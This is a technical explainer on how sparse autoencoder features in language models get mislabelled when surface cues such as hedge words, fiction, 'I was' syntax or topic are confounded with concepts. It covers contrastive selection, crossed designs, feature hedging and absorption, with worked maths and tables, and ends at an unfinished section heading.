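# Confounds in labelling sparse autoencoder features: hedging, fiction, syntax and topic mistaken for concepts

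## How a feature gets its label, and what the label claims

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as the activity of many thousands of units, called features, nearly all of which are inactive at any moment. Researchers hope that a feature will match something a person can recognise, such as a place, a grammatical form or an attitude, and they give it a short description, called a label. Usually a second language model writes the label after reading the passages on which the feature is most active. People rely on the labels to find out what a model represents, to monitor it, or to decide which features to manipulate. Labels go wrong because the passages that activate a feature tend to have more than one thing in common.

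Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, lists one with two labels. It is number 113148 of the 131,072 features in an autoencoder for layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, and it is active on 0.144% of tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "telling stories". GPT-5 mini described it as a detector of past-tense first-person narrative markers, above all the sequence "I was". The two labels agree on many texts, since people who tell a story about themselves often write "I was". But a fairy tale in the third person fits only the first label, and a letter that begins "I was under the impression that the warranty covered batteries" fits only the second.

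The two labelling models used different prompts, which may explain some of their disagreement. Gemini used Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, which supplies the most strongly activating token with 24 tokens of surrounding text and requires a concise answer. GPT-5 mini used Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, adapted from a method that OpenAI devised for single neurons. But models can also disagree when they share a prompt. Three OpenAI models used the OpenAI prompt to label feature 3553 in layer 6 of Gemma 2B. GPT-4o mini's label described economic agreements or negotiations, while the labels from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o described place names. Beside all three labels, Neuronpedia displays part of a citation to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, which fits neither description. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose *DECODE* system helps people check labels by eye, treat contradictory labels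 for a single feature as a common problem.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At every token and every layer, a language model holds a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, to which each successive layer adds its own contribution. This running total is the residual stream. Its individual entries seldom mean anything by themselves. The working assumption behind sparse autoencoders is that the vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a stock far larger than the number of entries, and the autoencoder tries to learn that stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, used this form (with the symbols slightly simplified):

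$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\right]$$

Here **x** is the residual-stream vector at one token and *F* is the number of features. The encoder compares **x** with a learned pattern **w**ᵢ for each feature and adds a learned offset *b*ᵢ. ReLU sets any negative result to zero, so a feature whose pattern matches poorly stays off. The output is the feature's activation, *f*ᵢ(**x**). The decoder starts from a constant **b** and adds each active feature's direction **d**ᵢ, scaled by its activation, to get **x̂**, the reconstruction of **x**.

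Training minimises the loss 𝓛, an average over many tokens. Its left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other term penalises activations with weight λ, which pushes most of them to zero. This term multiplies each activation by the length of its direction **d**ᵢ, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest activations at each token. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), an essay on what these tools are good for, explains this design in its primer.

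The largest of the three autoencoders in the Claude study had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The features can therefore miss up to 35% of that variance.

The autoencoder's loss does not measure meaning. Training rewards any direction that helps reconstruct the vector with few active features, and a direction that tracks a recurring word may do this as well as one that tracks an idea. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the pressure towards sparsity can even favour the word. Peng and colleagues distinguish features from concepts, which people often conflate in casual usage. A feature is a number that the autoencoder computes, and a concept is a quality that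 a text has or lacks and that people can describe in ordinary language. Anyone who labels a feature is asserting that the number tracks the quality, and that assertion needs separate evidence.

### The usual labelling routine

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give a detailed example of the labelling process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the language model over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they chose 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, listed the strength of each activation, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a concise description of the pattern. A language model then used the description to predict which of a set of other passages activate the feature. In their comparison of labelling methods, they tested each description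 on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. They put the cost of writing descriptions for a million features at $200, which explains why almost nobody labels by hand at scale.

A feature's label depends on which passages the labeller is given. Many labellers use only the top-activating texts, where the feature reaches its highest values. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written this way are concise and specific but fit the feature's weaker activations badly. Labels written from passages sampled across the whole activation range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Passage length matters too. If a labeller is given 40 passages of 32 tokens each, they are too short to show that they all come from, say, the second half of a ghost story.

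The label also depends on which part of the passage the labeller attends to. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, describes a feature (from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder) that the older OpenAI prompt had labelled "citation numbers". In the example texts, the token right after the peak of activity was always "8". The older prompt had directed the labeller's attention to the peak itself, where this pattern was hard to see.

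Even a labeller that looks in the right place has to choose how general to make the label, and the top-activating texts do not settle that choice. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fitted that word, but new texts written to match the label failed to activate the feature. A label can also be too narrow. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined a feature of the small model GPT-2 that Neuronpedia labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The feature fired on 47.5% of all inputs, with similar strength across the different senses of 232 ambiguous words, among them "foot", "church" and "cell". Checking how often it fired would have been enough to reject the label.

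### Contrastive selection

Many studies start with a concept rather than a feature, such as reasoning or deception, and look for the features that go with it. In contrastive selection, researchers collect one set of texts with the concept and another without it, then keep the features whose activation differs most between the two.

Ma and colleagues set out the procedure in their study of supposed reasoning features. For each text they took a feature's highest activation at any token, so that one text yields one number. They then computed Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the distance between two groups:

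$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{1} - \bar{a}_{0}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1 - 1)s_1^2 + (n_0 - 1)s_0^2}{n_1 + n_0 - 2}}$$

The subscript 1 marks texts with the concept, and 0 marks texts without it. The numerator is the difference between the two average activations. The denominator *s* pools the standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₀ of the two groups, weighted by the numbers of texts *n*₁ and *n*₀, so *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 counts as a large effect. The study ranked all features by *d* and kept the top 100 as candidates.

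A feature can have a high *d* for uncertainty without representing uncertainty. Suppose a feature only detects the word "perhaps", with an activation of 4 on any text that contains the word and 0 on every other text. A researcher looking for an uncertainty feature gathers ten texts by uncertain writers, eight of which contain "perhaps", and ten by confident writers, two of which contain it. The average activations are 3.2 and 0.8. Both groups have a standard deviation of about 1.69, so *d* is 2.4 divided by 1.69, or 1.42. That is far above the threshold for a large effect, so the researcher adds the feature to the list of uncertainty features. If the researcher had chosen the texts so that "perhaps" occurred in five from each group, both averages would have been 2 and *d* would have been zero.

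### Three predictions

Giving a feature a semantic label, one that names a meaning rather than a form, implies three predictions about new text. The feature should fire when the concept is present. It should not fire when a text contains only a surface cue, a property of wording, grammar, genre or subject that often accompanies the concept but can occur without it. And it should still fire when someone rewords the text but keeps the concept. Ma and colleagues set very similar criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be active specifically on reasoning, inactive on text that only uses phrases typical of reasoning, and stable under paraphrase.

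The usual routine tests only the prediction about presence, and tests it only partly. It checks whether the description fits passages where the feature is active, rather than starting with passages that contain the concept and checking whether the feature responds. Passages where the feature is inactive could reveal misses, where the concept is present but the feature doesn't respond, but random ones rarely do. If a concept occurs in one text in a hundred and the feature misses half of those, only about one inactive text in 200 contains a miss, so a sample of 100 may well contain none. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this asymmetry. They had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations of each showcase feature against its label, and said they had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that matches the label.

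Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated the misses by showing a language model 15 activating passages for each feature, without any label, and having it write ten similar texts. They counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with labelling scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor texts are unlikely to explain these failures. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real activating passages, compared with 83% of further real passages. The 6% share is modest, but the study had already excluded rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened passages, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

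Scoring barely tests the prediction about surface cues. Testing it requires non-activating passages that contain the cue but lack the concept, and random web text supplies few of these for any particular cue. Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of non-activating passages needs refinement. Scoring does not test rewording at all, because the scoring passages come unaltered from the same corpus as the labelling passages. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature description as a hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They rate selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for a label, and success on unseen examples as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence they ask for hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept closely enough to activate a feature that tracks something else.

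### Confounds and crossed designs

A surface cue is a confound when it occurs together with the concept in the texts examined and could explain the activation instead. In the invented example, "perhaps" was a confound because uncertain writers used it four times as often as confident ones. Whether a cue is a confound therefore depends on the texts, and a researcher can remove the confound by building a collection in which the cue is equally common with and without the concept.

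The standard remedy is a crossed design, in which the researcher varies concept and cue independently so that the test set contains texts with both, with neither, and with each one alone. A feature that follows the concept is active in texts with the concept whether or not the cue is present, and the reverse holds for a feature that follows the cue. Some features are active only when both are present, which a plain comparison of texts with and without the concept would never reveal.

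Templeton and colleagues tested a label by hand for a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The feature could plausibly have been labelled "code error" or "typo". It did not fire on typos in English prose, but it did fire on code that divides by zero, where nothing is misspelt, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. These results supported "code error", although the team suspected that many other features represent other kinds of error.

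*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) applied the idea systematically. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between them without loss, so a researcher can change a sentence's script and nothing else. Karne added English and Russian versions, paraphrases and unrelated sentences, for 3,600 texts in all, to vary script, language, wording and meaning separately. Features with content labels missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. That gap is an upper bound, because Karne had picked features that already fired on the English and Russian versions. This selection does not inflate the comparison between alphabets, where the features missed Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Latin.

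Four kinds of surface cue cause most of the labelling errors discussed here: hedging words, fiction, syntax and topic. For each, the table gives an invented pair of sentences, one with only the concept and the other with only the cue.

| Cue | Label in doubt | Concept without the cue | Cue without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging: "perhaps" | Uncertainty | I have no idea which of these keys opens the shed. | Perhaps you would like to sit down while I fetch your coat. |
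| Fiction: a fantasy tale | Deception | The manager told the auditor that the invoices had burned, and they were in his desk. | The dragon folded its wings and told the knight the truth about the crown. |
| Syntax: "I was" | Telling stories | A fisherman finds a ring inside a pike, and by nightfall the whole village wants it. | I was under the impression that the warranty covered batteries. |
| Topic: medicine | Pain | My shoulder has been killing me since we moved the piano. | The clinic opens at eight and stocks bandages and splints. |

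One pair is weak evidence, because the two sentences also differ in length, vocabulary and many other respects. A usable test needs many pairs per family, as well as texts that have both properties or neither.

A feature that reliably marks fiction, hedging words or a verb form is a good feature for that pattern, since language models have to track such patterns to predict text. The error is in giving it the wrong label. Kim and colleagues' scheme for diagnosing bad labels includes two categories, "Missed Syntax" and "Missed Context", for features with a coherent pattern that the labelling model left out of its description. In both cases, they attribute the fault to the labeller. The label also determines which tests are fair. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a lexical feature may stop firing when its words are replaced. If a paraphrase without "perhaps" stops a feature from firing,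 that result supports the label "the word 'perhaps'" but counts against the label "uncertainty".

A wrong label causes harm when someone acts on it. If an auditor monitors a fiction feature labelled "deception", they will get false alarms from fantasy novels and miss the manager hiding invoices in his desk. If it were labelled correctly, the same feature could help the auditor set aside role-play transcripts before looking for lies.

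## Why a feature can follow a surface cue instead of the concept

Suppose a feature labelled "uncertainty" turns out to respond to the word "perhaps". The error could have arisen in training, selection or labelling. The autoencoder may have learned a feature for the word but none for the attitude. It may have learned both, and the selection step ranked the word's feature higher. Or the labeller may have seen a feature that reliably detects "perhaps" and wrongly concluded that it represents uncertainty.

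The fix depends on which stage went wrong. If the labeller read too much into the feature, a new label is enough. If the selection step failed, the researcher can rank the features again on a dataset that crosses the concept with the surface cue. If the autoencoder has no feature for the concept, neither fix will help, and the researcher needs another autoencoder or another method.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from the model's activations, can help locate the fault. If a probe can detect the concept but no single feature can, the information is present in the model and the autoencoder has failed to capture it in one feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) made this comparison for the first letter of a word, a property with a known right answer. It used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's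 Gemma 2 models, and compared the probe for each letter with the feature closest to it in direction. No autoencoder matched the probe's accuracy. For a concept such as uncertainty, the probe must also be trained on a crossed design, or it may learn to detect the word "perhaps" instead of the concept.

Labelling errors can stay hidden when a feature is checked on only one kind of text. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes a feature of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small that encodes islands and beaches in web text but fires inside nested indentation in computer code. "Islands and beaches" is a fair label for web text, which the autoencoder was trained on, but a labelling routine that samples only web text would miss the indentation.

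### Sparsity and the stable cue

Ma and colleagues, whose study of supposed reasoning features supplied the selection procedure above, also give a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might keep a cue and lose the concept. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as a sum of two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{g} \in \mathrm{span}\{\mathbf{v}_2, \dots, \mathbf{v}_k\}$$

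The direction **v**₁ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", that is present at the same strength *a* in every reasoning text. The vector **g** represents everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another: phrasing, the division into steps, rhetorical structure. It has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution spread evenly over *k* − 1 directions, all at right angles to **v**₁ and to each other. Each of its coordinates has variance 1/(*k* − 1), so its average squared length is 1 however many directions there are. The total variation, *b***g**, therefore has an average squared length, or energy, of *b*².

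The model then gives the decoder a perfect dictionary **W**, with one feature for each of the *k* directions, and chooses the activations **z** that minimise

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

where the right-hand term is λ times the sum of the absolute activations. Because the directions are at right angles, the problem breaks up into one small problem per direction. If **h** has the coordinate *x* along some direction, the best activation *z* there minimises (*x* − *z*)² + λ|*z*|. For a positive *x*, setting the derivative to zero gives *z* = *x* − λ/2, unless *x* is smaller than λ/2, in which case the best *z* is zero. Negative coordinates behave in the mirror-image way. This operation, soft-thresholding, moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and erases those that were closer to zero than that.

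The cue loses λ/2 once. The variation loses it in every direction, and the more directions it has, the smaller each coordinate is to begin with. A typical coordinate has size *b*/√(*k* − 1), so the severity of the loss depends on the ratio of the threshold to that size:

$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{k-1}} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Ma and colleagues prove that the average energy recovered from the variation obeys

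$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|_2^2\right] \;\le\; b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

With *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. The table compares variation spread over 100 directions with the same amount spread over 900. Its row of exact energies uses a formula from the proof, 2*b*²[(1 + *u*²)(1 − Φ(*u*)) − *u*φ(*u*)], where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function.

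| | *k* − 1 = 100 | *k* − 1 = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical coordinate | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| *u* | 1 | 3 |
| Bound on recovered energy (out of 1) | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| Exact recovered energy | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| Coordinates that survive, on average | 32 | 2 or 3 |

A cue of strength 1 keeps 0.9 of its strength in both columns, or 81% of its energy. The bound is loose, because the energy recovered is about a third of the bound with 100 directions and about a seventh with 900.

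Autoencoders that drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations behave similarly. They recover at most a fraction *K*/(*k* − 1) × (2 ln(2(*k* − 1)) + 2) of the variation's energy, which is 19% for *K* = 10 and 900 directions. But a cue with *a* = 0.2, a fifth of the whole variation's typical size, falls outside the top ten at most 3 times in 100,000.

The selection step would still pick the cue's feature even if some of the variation survived. The cue's feature is active in every reasoning text, whereas by the same arithmetic any one direction of variation survives in 32% of them when *u* is 1 and in 0.3% when *u* is 3. Features for the variation would therefore have a much lower Cohen's *d*.

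### What the theorem assumes

The example's conclusion is sensitive to the values of λ, *b* and *k*, which are illustrative. If *b* is 10 instead of 1, with 900 directions and the same λ, then *u* falls to 0.3. The autoencoder then recovers about 60% of the variation's energy, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments and say that it leaves out training dynamics.

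Assuming a perfect dictionary removes every fault that comes from learning the wrong directions, but it also fixes the directions in advance, whereas a trained autoencoder learns its own. If reasoning takes a few dozen common forms instead of spreading out in an even Gaussian cloud, the autoencoder could learn a direction for each form. Dorrell shows that very wide dictionaries tend towards this outcome, and that in the limit they can give every distinct direction in the data its own feature. A researcher might then find one feature for checking an answer by substitution and another for splitting a problem into cases, but none for reasoning in general.

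The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the concept has no stable direction of its own. The Gaussian has mean zero, so the cue is the only thing that all reasoning texts share in this model. If a component *c***v**ₒ were also present whenever the text contained reasoning, with **v**ₒ at right angles to the other directions, soft-thresholding would reduce its strength from *c* to *c* − λ/2, the same reduction as for the cue. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours what is constant over what varies, not that it favours words over meanings. Whether a given concept is at risk depends on how the language model represents it. The "code error" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fired on similar bugs in Python, C and Scheme, suggests that some abstract properties have a stable direction.

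Even when a cue and a concept each have a stable direction, the autoencoder may merge them into one feature. Suppose the two always occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate features would need a total activation of 2. A single feature along the diagonal between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41, so a penalty on total activation favours the single feature. Separate features become worthwhile only if the training text often shows one property without the other.

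The experiments in the same paper can't show which of these situations holds. Injecting a few words activated many of the supposed reasoning features, as the model would predict, but the experiments tested only features that contrastive selection had already ranked highly. They would have missed a true reasoning feature further down the list. Ma and colleagues say that information about reasoning may be distributed over many features, or stored in a non-linear form that single features can't express.

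### Feature hedging

An autoencoder with fewer features than there are properties to represent can merge correlated properties into one feature. This training fault is called feature hedging, and it is unrelated to hedging words such as "perhaps".

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated hedging with a single-feature autoencoder. They trained it on artificial activations made from two properties, A and B, whose directions were at right angles. A was present 25% of the time. B was present in a fifth of the cases with A, and never without it. Ideally, the feature would represent A and ignore B. But the trained feature also included B in both its encoder and its decoder, at about a quarter of the weight of A.

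Mixing some of B into the feature's direction lowers the average squared error. In a simplified version, the feature activates with strength 1 whenever A is present. If its direction is purely A, the reconstruction is perfect in the 80% of those cases without B and has a squared error of 1 in the other 20%, for an average of 0.2. If the direction is A plus a fifth of B, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 in the cases without B and 0.8² = 0.64 in the cases with it. The average falls to 0.16 because the reduction in the cases with B outweighs the small error added in the rest.

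A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove this mixing, because B never occurred without A, so adding B to the pattern did not make the feature fire more often. When the team also let B occur in 10% of the cases without A, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When they made the two properties negatively correlated, the feature took on a negative amount of B, and the penalty again made no difference. With a second feature available, the autoencoder learned both properties correctly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated.

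Suppose a hedged feature combines uncertainty with the phrase "I'm not sure". It would fire on uncertain text in general, and more strongly where the phrase appears. Its top-activating texts would then be full of the phrase, and a labeller who reads only those would probably name the phrase and miss the broader concept. A researcher who tests the feature by adding the phrase to confident text may see a weak response, which is hard to interpret as either a pass or a failure.

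Chanin and colleagues looked for the same fault in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small open-weight models. They added 64 new features to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old features' directions shifted along the new ones, after subtracting the shift expected along random directions. If an old feature's direction had included part of a property that now has its own feature, further training should remove that part. The shift was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any width up to 65,536. In one case, a new feature fired on links to stylesheets in web pages, and the old feature that shifted most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This is a single, selected example, but it shows the kind of pair to expect, a general element of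 form and a specific thing that often accompanies it.

Making an autoencoder wider may not prevent this mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports similar mixing in autoencoders that had a feature for every property but could not activate enough of them at once. In an artificial data set with 50 properties, 11 were active on average, but the autoencoder could activate only five features. It learned mixtures of properties, with a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one. The paper concludes that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active features. For real language models, this conclusion rests on indirect measures, because nobody has a list of the true properties to compare against.

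### Feature absorption

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one property (the child) occurs only when another (the parent) is present. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An autoencoder with a feature for "short" and a general feature for "starts with S" would have to activate both on that word. It can save one activation by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and keeping the general feature off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general feature now misses a word that starts with S.

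Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial properties and four features. Property 0 was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. They then made property 1 occur only with property 0. The feature for property 0 stopped firing whenever property 1 was present, and the feature for property 1 added both properties' directions to the reconstruction. The other two features were unaffected.

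The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looks like a detector of words that start with S and scores 0.81 out of 1 on F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, but it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" probe as feature 6510's, but on this word it is about five times as active as feature 6510 usually is, so it supplies a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, several hundred in all.

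First letters are convenient for testing because the correct answer is always known. Labels for concepts such as deception can't be checked with the same certainty, and a concept and its cues rarely form a strict hierarchy, in which one property never occurs without the other. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that absorption also occurs when the overlap is imperfect, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. If the properties also vary in strength, the general feature sometimes fires weakly instead of not firing at all. For the strict case, Dorrell derives from the training objective alone that an optimal autoencoder cannot contain a feature that fires only while another is active. In an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, he found no pair that broke this rule among about 3,700 features on web text, but he did find violations on code and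 French.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the specific features disappear and only the general one remains, so that "apple" and "banana" collapse into "fruit". In its model, every member of a family has a shared part of length 1 and a distinct part of length α. When *n* members are present, one family feature gives a lower training loss than *n* specific ones if the penalty for each active feature exceeds α²*n*/(*n* − 1). For α = 0.5, that threshold is 0.5 with two members present and about 0.31 with five. The formula agreed with artificial data. The evidence from Pythia-160m, a small open model, is more tentative, because the team developed its measure after finding that the preregistered one depended heavily on family size. The new measure did hold up on word families that weren't used to design it. If the result carries over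 to larger models, a labeller looking for a feature for a specific concept may find only one for its general topic.

Hedging and absorption produce different patterns in a crossed design. The table shows the patterns that the toy results imply when the concept is uncertainty and the cue is "I'm not sure". A text with the cue but not the concept might be a review of an album called "I'm Not Sure".

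| What the feature tracks | Concept only | Cue only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| The cue | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| The concept, with the cue hedged in | Fires | Weak or silent | Fires more strongly |
| The concept, with the cue absorbed elsewhere | Fires | Silent | Weak or silent |

The bottom row is easy to misread. The supposed uncertainty feature may work well on every other expression of doubt but not respond to "I'm not sure which train to take", because "I'm not sure" has its own feature that carries the concept there. A researcher who sees no response may wrongly decide that the first feature has nothing to do with uncertainty. A miss on an obvious example is therefore a reason to check which other features fired on it before rejecting the label.

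Making an autoencoder narrower worsens hedging but reduces absorption, and making it wider does the opposite. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train a nested series of smaller dictionaries inside a large one, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved several benchmark scores by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in training, though they do not expect any single weighting to remove both problems for every feature.

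## Hedging words mistaken for uncertainty or reasoning

Neuronpedia lists a feature labelled "uncertainty/hedging". It is number 90056 in an autoencoder for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label. The label combines two claims that need different tests, because uncertainty is a state of knowledge and hedging is a way of writing. The entry gives little basis for choosing between them, since it shows no activating texts, and among the ten tokens that the feature promotes most, only the Chinese word for "possibility" has an obvious link to either.

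Labels like this one can conflate four properties: hedge words such as "perhaps" and "might", a polite or cautious register, the model's own lack of knowledge, and reconsideration during reasoning. A chat model that can't recall a date may show all four at once: "I'm sorry, I'm not certain, but perhaps it was 1912. Wait, let me check that." Each can also occur without the others, as in these invented texts.

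| Property | Text with only this property |
|---|---|
| Hedge words | The translator wrote "perhaps" in all nine places. |
| Polite, cautious register | Thank you for your patience. Please consult a pharmacist before changing the dose. |
| Lack of knowledge | The footballer Marek Tolliver was born in Leeds on 4 March 1991. |
| Reconsideration | 17 × 6 = 112. Check: 17 × 5 = 85, and 85 + 17 = 102. The answer is 102. |

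A model's lack of knowledge may not show in the text. Marek Tolliver is an invented player, but a model's sentence about him looks just like a true sentence about a real one. To build test texts for lack of knowledge, a researcher has to question the model to test its knowledge, and the results may not carry over to another model.

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how far expressed doubt and lack of knowledge diverge. They sampled several answers to each of many trivia questions and had a larger model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They estimated the underlying uncertainty by grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group. The entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation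 between the two measures was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third, PopQA.

The lowest figure probably exaggerates the gap. Llama declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions. When a model declines every time, its answers all mean the same thing, so its entropy is low even though it expresses strong doubt. Ji and colleagues call this an artefact of the measure.

They also found a single direction in the model's activations that controls how much doubt its answers express. They computed it without an autoencoder, by subtracting the average activation for questions that received assertive answers from the average for questions that received hedged ones. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A sparse autoencoder feature close to this direction would rank highly in any comparison of hedged and assertive answers.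 But labelling it "uncertainty" would mislead readers who took the word to mean that the model doesn't know the answer.

### Selecting features by vocabulary

A selection method can favour hedge words before anyone writes a label. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They first ranked words by how much more often each appeared in DeepSeek-R1's solutions than in reference solutions to the same problems. They then dropped words common in published books and chose ten that seemed to indicate reasoning. They associate "perhaps" with uncertainty, "however" with reflection and "alternatively" with exploration.

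Their ReasonScore measures how strongly a feature's activity concentrates around the ten words. It counts a token as near a word if it falls within a window that runs from two tokens before the word to three after it. With slightly simplified notation, the score of feature *i* is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}, \qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

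Here μ is the feature's average activation, either on tokens near the ten words or on tokens far from them. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share. The number *p*ᵢ(*r*) is the fraction of the feature's activity near the words that belongs to word *r*, and *H*ᵢ measures how evenly that activity spreads over the ten. The team set α to 0.7.

The *H* term penalises features that detect single words. A feature that responds equally to all ten words has *H* = 1 and keeps its whole left-hand share. One that responds equally to five keeps 78% of it, and one that responds to a single word keeps none. But the term does not penalise a feature that detects hedge-like words as a class, even if that feature has no connection with reasoning.

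The subtraction could also rank a feature that follows reconsideration below one that follows only the ten words. Suppose two features are equally active near those words, but one also fires when the model corrects its arithmetic without using any of them. That extra activity falls outside the windows, so it lowers the feature's score.

Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that appeared to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They used text from the same reasoning corpus that had supplied the scores, where words associated with reasoning and the reasoning itself usually occur together.

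They also offer evidence that the features affect the model, which they steered by adding each feature's direction at twice the feature's maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 lowered it by two points at most, and 8 lowered it by up to four. The largest gain on any benchmark came from feature 61104, which the team read as uncertainty. It raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four of the 30 problems. The steered model's reasoning was slightly shorter, so extra length does not explain the gain. Feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning on MATH-500 by 20.5% and raised accuracy from 93.2% to 94.0%.

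To find out when the features arise, the team trained autoencoders on the base model and the reasoning model, using ordinary text and reasoning text. None of the 46 features had a close match in the base model on ordinary text, and 4% had one in the base model on reasoning text. In the reasoning model on reasoning text, 51% or 60% had a close match, depending on the order of training.

These results are good evidence that many of the features are part of how a reasoning model writes and that some of them influence its answers, but they don't show whether the features represent words like "wait" or the revision that accompanies them. Training a model to reason teaches it both to revise its work and to write "wait" as it does, so features for both would appear at the same stage. Making a model write "wait" more often could also make it revise more. Ma and colleagues note that earlier work had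 improved scores on such benchmarks with simple lexical interventions. They tested features from the same autoencoder but chose them by contrastive selection, not by ReasonScore.

### The "exploratory reasoning" feature

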